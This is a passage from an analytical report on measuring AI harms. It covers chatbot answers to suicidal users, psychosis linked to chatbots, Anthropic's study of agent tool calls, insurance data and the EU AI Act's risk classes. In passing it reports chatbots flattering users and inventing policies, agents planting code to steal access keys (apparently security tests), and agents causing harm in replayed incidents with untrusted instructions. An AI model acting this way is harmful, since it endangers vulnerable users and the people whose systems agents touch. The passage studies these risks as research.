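The 0.15% comes from one company in October 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues apply it to the number of users of every chatbot in both years. The threefold growth in relevant conversations therefore comes entirely from growth in users, and would be the same if the percentage were 0.01% or 5%.

The finding that the total rose depends on this assumption. If 0.25% of users had relevant conversations in 2024, about 6.7 million such conversations would have produced 4 million undesired answers, the same number as in 2025. Any higher share in 2024 would mean that the total fell. Nobody has published a figure for 2024. The share might have been lower then, if people have since become more willing to confide in chatbots, or higher, if the people who adopted them later had fewer problems. The fall in the rate per conversation depends less on the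 assumption, because the 0.15% appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

Other chatbots may also differ from ChatGPT. Google had released no equivalent figure for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personalities, had 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases. Its users could well have relevant conversations more often. The estimate also adds up the users of different chatbots, so it double-counts anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini. That probably explains why its total is 243 million weekly users in a country of about 340 million people.

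The fall in the rate per conversation depends instead on the shares of undesired answers in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. So the true rates were probably lower than 60% and 8%, and the total lower than 4 million. Mengesha and colleagues also had no data on the models before GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so they assumed that earlier models did as badly as GPT-4o.

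The tests all show that the answers improved, but by different amounts. A fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who graded a set of hard conversations for OpenAI found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o. If the share had fallen by 52%, from 60% to 29%, the total for 2025 would be about 5 million, and the rate per conversation would still have fallen, to about 41%. But December 2025 would have had about 450,000 conversations with an undesired answer, more than three times as many as January 2024.

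### Why 12 entries can't be divided by 4 million

An underreporting rate has to compare recorded and actual cases of the same harm, as the drug studies do. Dividing the AIID's 12 matching entries for 2025 by 4 million therefore doesn't show that the database catches one case in 330,000. The 4 million are conversations with a poor answer, most of which probably led to no injury. For example, nobody would expect a news story about a chatbot failing to suggest a helpline if the user was safe the next morning.

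The ratio also depends on what counts as one case. Only six of the 12 entries describe individuals, and counting just those would give a ratio of 1 in 670,000. The ratio would be 1 in 36 if it used the upper estimate of all the harms the entries describe, which is 110,025. The 1 in 36 figure is partly circular, because one of the largest entries is about an OpenAI statement on suicidal users, and the 4 million also depends on OpenAI's data.

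To measure underreporting of deaths, researchers could take a random sample of suicides, examine the chat histories with the families' consent, and check how many of the deaths involving a chatbot are in the database. They would still have to determine whether the chatbot contributed to each death. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI at least once a week for mental health support. If the same share of the roughly 50,000 Americans who die by suicide each year did so, about 17,000 of them would have used AI for support shortly before their deaths, even if it had no effect on any of them.

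### Psychosis in hospital records

Clinicians differ in how often they see psychosis linked to chatbots. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news but did not see one. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Both accounts can be accurate because patients are not spread evenly across clinics.

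Vanderbilt's clinicians then searched the hospital's records. Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, looked for words such as "ChatGPT" in notes written between December 2022 and April 2026. They discarded notes that weren't about AI and patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis, which left 73 people. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into three groups:

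| Group | Patients | In a first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis", linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 18% |
| Delusions about AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 29% |

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 215,712 patients received mental health care at Vanderbilt during the period. The rate is therefore 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700 patients over nearly three and a half years. It can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, which is the share of users who show possible symptoms from any cause in a given week.

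The Vanderbilt rate probably underestimates the risk to patients who use chatbots. Most of the 215,712 patients did not have psychosis, and many may never have used a chatbot. If a third had used one, the rate among users would be about 1 in 2,600. The search also could find only cases in which someone had recorded that AI was involved. Lee (2026) points out in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* that chatbot use may go unrecorded if nobody asks about it.

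The researchers found only 17 patients with psychosis and a record of harmless chatbot use, over a period in which hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots. This suggests that harmless use often went unrecorded. There were almost certainly more such patients, but a clinician has little reason to note that a patient used ChatGPT to write a letter. Because these cases are missing, it would be wrong to conclude that chatbots worsened the symptoms of 62% of users with psychosis (28 of 45).

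The high share of first-episode patients (61%) is a useful clue about who is vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people whose psychosis is just beginning are looking for explanations of strange experiences, and a chatbot will readily supply them. But first-episode patients are often young and may use chatbots more, and clinicians may take a fuller history from someone they have never treated. Either could raise the share even if first-episode patients are no more vulnerable than others. The sample is also small and from one hospital, and the raters used a scale that nobody has clinically validated.

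Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o, which was known for agreeing too readily with its users. The researchers highlight this timing, which growth in use could explain. If ChatGPT's weekly users grew linearly between the totals published for 2024, 2025 and early 2026, about 88% of all use during the study came after that release. About 25 of the 28 cases would then be expected after the release even if every model were equally risky.

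### Whether the chatbot caused the psychosis

Bergson and colleagues also rated the chatbot's role in each case. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and was the object of the delusion in six. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in only three. These ratings support the view that chatbots more often worsen psychosis than start it, but they are based on treatment notes, which can't show how the patients would have fared without the chatbot.

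In *You're Not Crazy*, psychiatrists describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. They had detailed logs of her chatbot conversations, so they could follow the belief as it formed. But a psychiatrist who was not involved told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that a retrospective case report can establish only a correlation.

Psychosis often begins after a trigger, such as a strong drug or a bereavement, in someone who is already vulnerable. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for onset, used AI for mental health advice. Many young people who develop psychosis will therefore have been talking to a chatbot when their first episode began, whether or not it contributed. In other cases, the chatbot may have brought forward an episode that something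 else would have triggered later.

Sheffield recommends that psychiatrists regularly ask patients how and how much they use AI. If clinics recorded the answers for every patient, including those with no problems, researchers could compare relapse rates between similar patients who do and don't use chatbots. These data would supply the denominator that the Vanderbilt records lack, though the comparison would still not be a randomised trial.

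## A study of one million actions by AI agents

A chatbot can harm people through what it tells them, and an AI agent can also do harm by deleting a file, sending an email or moving money. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Each use of a tool is a tool call. An agent that fixes a bug might make one call to read a file, another to edit it and another to run a test.

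The study, published on 18 February 2026, covers 998,481 tool calls. Anthropic drew them at random from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Claude read each call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The risk scale runs from 1, where an error would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy is high when the agent seems to operate independently and low when it follows explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters, as Clio does with conversations, and averaged the scores in each cluster.

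Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field had more than a few per cent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. The table shows some of the clusters that Anthropic listed for their high risk or autonomy.

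| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

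### Whether the vast majority of actions are low-risk

Anthropic concludes that "the vast majority of actions on our public API are low-risk". The scores support this, since most clusters have low average risk and even the riskiest one listed averages only 6. The conclusion is also plausible because programmers can usually test an agent's code and undo its changes.

But the scores don't measure how often anything went wrong, and a score of 2.2 doesn't correspond to any probability of harm or expected loss. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level and advises using the scores to compare actions, not as absolute measures. Cryptocurrency trading scored only half a point above meeting reminders, which seems low for an agent trading with someone's savings. However, Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were carried out, and many may have been simulated.

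The cluster averages can also hide dangerous calls. If 990 calls in a cluster score 1 and ten score 10, the average is 1.09. As with Clio, the minimum cluster size could hide a dangerous use that only a few companies have tried. Since Claude scored each call, the share of calls above a certain score would be a better test of the claim than the averages.

Other errors make agents look riskier than they are. Anthropic believes that many of the highest-risk clusters, including attempts to steal data, were security evaluations. Removing them would make ordinary customer use look even safer. But some serious agent incidents disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, and a count of customer use alone would leave those out.

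The study could underestimate or overestimate human oversight. A customer's staff may review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it, so some calls that seem unsupervised may not be. But when Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

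Humans also appeared to be involved less often in harder work, in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they may have been watching it work instead of approving actions in advance.

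Data from outside Anthropic suggest that this monitoring matters. *SWE-chat* (2026), which presents a public collection of real coding sessions, reports interruptions in 4.5% of turns and user pushback against the agent's output in 45.7%. Most of the pushback probably concerned ordinary bugs, but an agent whose user objects in nearly half of turns could do more damage if nobody were checking its output.

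### Long jobs fill the sample

Anthropic sampled individual calls, so a task that takes more calls is more likely to appear in the sample. Suppose agents complete 50 coding tasks of 100 calls each and 50 bank transfers of two calls each. The transfers are half of the tasks but about 2% of the calls.

Anthropic (2026) describes a similar effect in its Economic Index report for March. Claude Code splits coding work into many small API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each as a distinct task. Coding's share of API traffic therefore depends partly on how the software divides its work. The February study acknowledges that long coding jobs are overrepresented. Its claim that most *actions* are low-risk may well be right, but showing that most *uses* of agents are low-risk would require a sample of tasks or customers.

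### From one action to a whole task

Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If each call has a chance q of being irreversible, and calls are independent, a task of n calls has a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of including at least one irreversible call. The table uses Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for q.

| Calls in the task | Chance of at least one irreversible call |
|---|---|
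| 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 40 | 27% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 500 | 98% |

A typical Claude Code session has roughly forty calls. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found around four turns per session and an average of ten actions per prompt. Some prompts led to more than 100 actions.

Real calls are not independent. An agent that answers customers' emails may take irreversible actions all day, while one that reorganises a test copy of some code may never take any. At a rate of 0.8%, tasks of 100 calls contain 0.8 irreversible calls on average, however those calls are distributed. The share of tasks with at least one irreversible call would be 55% if calls were independent, but it could be as low as 0.8%, if all the irreversible calls fell in tasks made up of nothing else, or as high as 80%, if no task had more than one.

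Irreversible actions seem likely to be somewhat concentrated in certain tasks. If 8% of the calls in a tenth of tasks were irreversible, and none in the rest, about 10% of all tasks would contain an irreversible action. But many tasks may end with a single irreversible step, such as sending the finished report, which would raise that share. Anthropic can't measure the share from its API data because it can't reliably link separate calls into sessions. It can link them in Claude Code, so it could count the sessions there that contain an irreversible action.

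An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. Most emails to customers, for example, do no damage. Whether an agent does harm seems to depend heavily on the situation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) replayed agent incidents with five models, which caused harm in 208 sessions. Only 14 of these sessions came from situations in which the same model caused harm in fewer than three of five repeats. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did no harm in 138 sessions that contained untrusted instructions, but it did harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker.

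Those sessions came from known incidents, so they can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs in everyday use. They suggest that multiplying an average risk per call by the number of calls would overstate the danger of most tasks and badly understate it for a few. A million harmless calls in familiar situations are also weak evidence that a call in an unfamiliar situation will be harmless.

### Whether agents have moved into riskier work

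Anthropic expected agents to spread from software into fields with higher stakes. Later data show that agents have spread, but it is less clear whether their work has become riskier.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the broadest independent evidence. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Over the period, tools that let an agent change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, drove much of this growth.

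Most of these action tools support what Stein calls medium-stakes work, such as editing files, although tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Stein's ratings are compatible with Anthropic's because the two use different scales. Stein rates a tool by how consequential decisions are in the occupation it supports, so a trivial action can count as high-stakes if the occupation involves consequential decisions. Stein also estimates use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

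Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. The share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%, and the share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. The increase in operating software is a modest move towards riskier work, since deploying fixes to live applications was among the riskier clusters in the February study.

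Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work, is used for a very different mix of tasks. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classified 1.2 million sessions from May 2026. Business processes, such as reconciling spreadsheets and compiling reports, made up 33.4% of them, and software development only 8.7%. Legal and compliance work accounted for 1.3% and customer support for 0.8%, so most of the growth outside coding seems to be in routine paperwork.

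OpenAI's agent, Codex, is spreading in the same way. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers outside software make up about 20% of users and that their number is growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that software work was still the largest category and that people were handing over longer jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more; by May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated those times, and all six researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors.

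Longer jobs probably mean more actions between human checks, and the number also depends on the product. Anthropic reports that the median Claude Code session producing a blog post or article contains one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork.

The distinction between agents and chatbots is also becoming less clear. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns. A study that samples only products sold as agents would miss the actions taken through ChatGPT.

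None of these later datasets includes risk scores like those from February, so they don't show whether the high-risk share of actions has risen. The number of high-risk actions has probably risen, because weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If the total number of actions grew as fast, there would be more than 2.5 times as many high-risk actions even if their share had halved.

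### What insurers' exclusions can show

Insurers need to know how often AI causes losses per unit of use, and how large those losses are, because they lose money when their estimates are wrong. For now, they mostly lack the data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers may therefore have to pay for losses they never priced.

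Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Trout and colleagues cite an April 2026 news report that Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb had won approval to drop AI coverage. Insurers may exclude a risk because they can't estimate it or because many customers could suffer losses at once, so these exclusions don't prove that AI is dangerous. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders. An insurer could reasonably refuse that risk even if the average use of AI were very safe.

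Silent coverage isn't evidence of safety either. In surveys cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and questions, but they suggest that some underwriters haven't looked closely at how their policyholders manage AI risk.

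### An index of incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues also tried to find out whether AI is becoming safer per unit of use. They wanted an absolute rate, like road deaths per mile, but no public data would support one, so they compared how fast incidents and use had grown. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where data existed, averaged four series into an incident index and five into a usage index, and divided one index by the other.

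| Series | Weakness that Trout and colleagues acknowledge |
|---|---|
| **Incidents** | |
| Generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database | Rise with press attention, but miss more cases as AI becomes routine |
| OpenAI's content removals, user notices and child-safety reports | Rise with better detection; include prevented harms and duplicates |
| Anthropic's banned accounts and child-safety reports | Rise with better detection; partly estimated, with no bans data for 2023 |
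| Lawsuits over generative AI | Reflect the legal market; mostly US cases, and allegations rather than proven harms |
| **Use** | |
| Monthly Gemini users | Measure how many people use it, not how much; largely miss businesses |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | The same |
| Daily messages to OpenAI | No data for 2023 |
| Tokens (units of text) that models process | Inflated by reasoning models and AI in Google Search; deflated by efficiency gains |
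| Business spending on model APIs (counted twice) | Omits companies' in-house models and ignores falling prices |

By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. When Trout and colleagues left out one series at a time, the result ranged from 11% to 31%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that omitted one or two series. It rose sharply in the other, which omitted the AI Incident Database and lawsuits, partly because the remaining company data barely covered 2023.

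These checks show that no single series produced the fall, but they can't detect a bias shared by several series. If the chance of an incident being recorded had also dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen just as far with no improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting outweighs press attention in the AI Incident Database. They argue that counting prevented harms makes their result conservative, but the index measures growth, so a constant overcount would cancel out. The result would be conservative only if the overcount had grown.

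The best-matched comparison uses OpenAI's data for both numbers. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. The full index fell by an average of 56% a year. Better detection may have hidden some of OpenAI's improvement, but the gap is a reason to trust the direction of the index more than the size of its fall. Even the direction applies mainly to chatbots, since most of the usage series cover consumers rather than agents.

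The index comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout and three of the other authors. The company stands to gain from a market for AI insurance, which requires risks large enough to worry customers but small enough to insure. Other authors work for insurers and brokers, one works for Anthropic, and one works for OpenAI. Disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI supply two of the four incident series. The paper does acknowledge the weaknesses of its data, and it calls its conclusion directional rather than definitive.

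They also warn that the worst losses are growing. In 2022, a typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated statements that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were filing wrongful death suits. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident grew fivefold, the expected loss per use would be unchanged.

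Insurance claims could eventually provide a better measure. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their claims with other incident data, and to base premiums partly on how much each customer uses AI. Insurers would then have records of both losses and AI use for the same customers, and would not depend on press reports. American anaesthetists and their insurers have pooled malpractice claims in this way to find safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that the death rate of patients fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, to 1 in 100,000, and that many give the project some of the credit. Claims would still miss harm to people who never learn that an AI agent caused it, and losses too small for anyone to pursue.

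## How the EU AI Act lets its risk classes be changed

Evidence of harm, from insurance claims or elsewhere, can change the legal class of an AI use only if the law provides a way to do so, and the EU AI Act provides two. The European Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses, or the exemption from it, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Parliament and the Council must pass a law to add a ban or a new area of high-risk use. By early December 2026, the Commission had not moved any use by delegated act, but a new law had changed several classes.

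### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product needing an outside safety check, or is itself such a product. Annex I lists the relevant laws, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The Commission can't add to that annex by delegated act.

Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which groups them into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains only a few specific uses. Employment, for example, includes targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

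The European Commission explained how it reads these rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines had been due by 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December. The guidelines are not binding, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* notes that national authorities are expected to follow them.

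A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's draft guidelines apply this definition to general-purpose systems too. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the chatbot counts as intended for them and is high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. If the final guidelines keep this reading, some general-purpose chatbots that seem to belong in the transparency tier could be high-risk.

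### An exemption based on the task

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed purpose if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The European Commission expects the provider to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
2. It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft.
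3. It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
4. It prepares for a later assessment, for example by translating documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by how well they would do the job is therefore always high-risk, while one that only converts CVs into a common format may be exempt.

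The four conditions for exemption depend on the kind of task a system performs, not on how often it causes harm. A provider can't exempt a ranking tool by proving that it has never harmed anyone, and a document sorter can meet the first condition even if no one has measured how often it loses applications.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't qualify a system for the exemption either. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission also wants to stop providers from splitting a system to avoid the rules. If one module summarises CVs, another scores them and a third recommends whom to interview, the Commission would assess all three as a single system. It would also assess linked AI agents as one system.

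### Who checks the provider's classification

The provider initially decides whether the exemption applies. If it claims the exemption, it must document its reasons before it sells the system, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop the registration. Parliament and the Council kept it but shortened it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons or the member states where the system is available, but they still have to enter the system's purpose and the condition they rely on. Researchers should therefore be able to count exemptions by purpose, but not judge whether the reasons were good. An authority won't be able to tell from the entry whether a system is available in its own country.

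If a provider wrongly concludes that its system has no listed purpose, the mistake won't appear in the register either. The provider isn't claiming the exemption, so it doesn't have to register the system or document its reasoning.

Article 80 deals with wrongly claimed exemptions. Each member state's market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, must evaluate an exempted system if they have sufficient reason to think it is high-risk. If it is, they order the provider to comply by a deadline, and they can restrict the system or have it withdrawn if the provider doesn't. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as with the best-known chatbots, the Omnibus gives most of these powers to the Commission's AI Office.

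### How the Commission can change the list

To add a use to Annex III under Article 7, the Commission must show that it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

The test for adding a use to the list is hard to apply because nobody measured the risk of the uses already on it. The Act also doesn't specify whether a new use must be as risky as the least risky listed use or a typical one.

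Article 7(2) sets eleven criteria for judging risk. The table applies them to CV screening.

| Criterion | What the Commission would look at for CV screening |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Filtering or ranking job applicants |
| Extent of use, actual or likely | Number of applications screened |
| Nature and amount of data | Work histories, with clues to age, sex, ethnicity or health |
| Autonomy, and whether a person can override the system | How often recruiters look at rejected applications |
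| Harm already caused, or significant concerns about it | Complaints, lawsuits, incident reports and audits |
| Potential extent of harm | Whether one tool rejects people at many employers |
| Dependence on the outcome | Whether applicants can refuse automated screening |
| Imbalance of power | Applicants' weak position towards employers |
| Whether the outcome can be reversed | Whether a rejected applicant can still get the job |
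| Benefits | Faster hiring, or fewer biased decisions than people make |
| Protection under other EU law | Equality and data protection law |

Dividing the harm already caused by the extent of use would give a base rate of harm, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to calculate it. The Commission may count heavy use as a reason to regulate, which makes sense if the concern is total harm. It could then list a widely used system with a low rate of harm, but might not list a rarely used one with a higher rate.

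The Commission can also change the four conditions for exemption. Under Article 6(6), it may add or modify a condition if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems with a listed purpose pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. It can't change the exception for profiling, which would require a new law.

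Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

It is unclear whether the Commission can use the power yet. *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the date the article starts to apply to listed uses, because the Omnibus postponed the whole section of the Act containing it. On a literal reading, the Commission would have only 20 months of the first five-year term to change the list.

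### What it would take to remove CV screening

If recruitment software companies asked the Commission to take CV screening off the high-risk list, they would need the number of applications the tools screen, which employers and vendors don't publish, and a count of harms that doesn't rely on complaints.

To count the harms, an auditor could have recruiters review a random sample of applications without seeing the software's decisions, then check how many of the applicants they judged suitable the software had rejected. Detecting discrimination takes a fairly large sample. If a tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable men and 12% of suitable women, an auditor needs about 3,800 suitable applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The audits would also have to cover more than the two or three best products, because removing recruitment software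 from the high-risk list would free every vendor from the high-risk duties.

A good result might still not persuade the Commission, because several of the criteria, such as applicants' dependence on the outcome and their weak position, have little to do with the software's accuracy. The companies would do better to argue that the tools discriminate less than human recruiters do, since the Commission must also weigh benefits.

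The condition on overall protection is probably the hardest to meet. If CV screening does little harm after the high-risk duties begin, the duties may be the reason, and removing them could bring the harm back. To find out, researchers could compare systems under the duties with older ones that are exempt. There should be many of these, because the Act applies to systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers of exempt systems won't have to report serious incidents under the Act, so the data on those systems would be worse.

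For now the evidence suggests the opposite. In its first yearly review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission mentions CV scanning among the employment incidents it found. A narrower change seems more realistic, such as a new condition that exempts one well-studied type of tool, though it would not exempt tools that profile applicants.

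### Why companion chatbots don't fit

Companion chatbots act as a friend or partner. There is growing evidence that chatbots can harm vulnerable users, but none of the eight areas covers companionship, consumer products or mental health.

Two of the Act's high-risk areas come close to covering companion and therapy chatbots. The first is biometrics, which includes emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A companion that analyses the user's voice for sadness could therefore already be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed messages is not. The second is essential services, which might include a therapy chatbot that a public health service offers to its patients, but a romantic companion app would be hard to classify as an essential service.

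So even if a careful study showed that companion chatbots injure one user in a thousand, the Commission probably could not add most of them to the list until Parliament and the Council created a new area.

One member state and several organisations raised the issue during the first review. The European Commission replied that other rules already cover some of these chatbots. Those that treat an illness can count as medical devices, the most manipulative may be illegal under Article 5, and all of them must make clear that they are machines. The Commission plans to monitor the rest and collect more evidence before it considers amending Annex III. It did not address whether the eight areas would allow such an amendment.

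The Commission found a significant number of disinformation incidents, including political deepfakes, that Annex III does not clearly cover. Because they fall within democratic processes, an area the Annex already lists, the Commission could add such uses by delegated act if it judged the risk high enough.

### The first yearly review

According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must review the high-risk uses and the banned practices every year. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider whether Annex III needs new or broader areas. It must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and then every four years. The Commission can propose amendments at any time, so it doesn't have to wait until 2028 to suggest an area for companion chatbots.

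The European Commission published its first yearly report on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, and recommended no change to Annex III. It had consulted the member states and the public, and examined 3,791 incidents from the OECD's news-based monitor. The incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest were almost a year old when the report appeared.

Nearly half of the incidents were outside the Act's scope or covered by other EU law, and about 10% concerned regulated products such as medical devices and cars. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents. Two thirds of those related to possible banned practices, which leaves about 380 incidents in the areas listed in Annex III.

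The Commission acknowledged that the monitor's records are incomplete, unverified and often too short to classify. It gave no figures on how much people use any of the systems, although extent of use is one of its criteria. It also cited the absence of recorded incidents as one reason not to extend the list to software that people use to teach themselves. That absence is weak evidence of low risk, since slow harms such as poor learning rarely make the news.

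In other cases the Commission relied on severity. It decided not to list cameras that catch traffic offenders, mainly because traffic fines have milder consequences than criminal charges. This argument is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on how many incidents journalists reported.

The public consultation drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 56 from civil society groups and five from consumer organisations. About a fifth of respondents wanted additions to the high-risk list. The Commission describes a substantial number as satisfied with the list, but that number includes everyone who skipped the question.

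Most of the member states that responded thought it too early to change anything, because the high-risk rules didn't yet apply. That is a reasonable objection to removing a use, since nobody can yet tell what the duties achieve. It is a weaker objection to adding one, because Article 7 lets the Commission rely on past harm, and even on documented allegations, whether or not the Act's duties apply yet.

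### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the legislators fast-tracked it so it would take effect before the high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

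| High-risk systems | Original start of duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that standards were ready, and by these dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

The European Parliament and Council also changed some of the classes themselves. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that create sexual images of children or of identifiable people who have not consented. A provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The Commission had found in its yearly review that the existing bans didn't cover such systems. But the review probably didn't cause the change,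 because negotiators had agreed on it 13 days before the review came out.

Another amendment, by contrast, narrowed the definition of a safety component. It no longer includes AI that only improves a product's convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This may settle some of the cases that appliedAI could not classify, such as software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance, and will probably lower the high-risk share of AI systems. AI safety components in machinery remain high-risk, but machinery law will set their detailed requirements.

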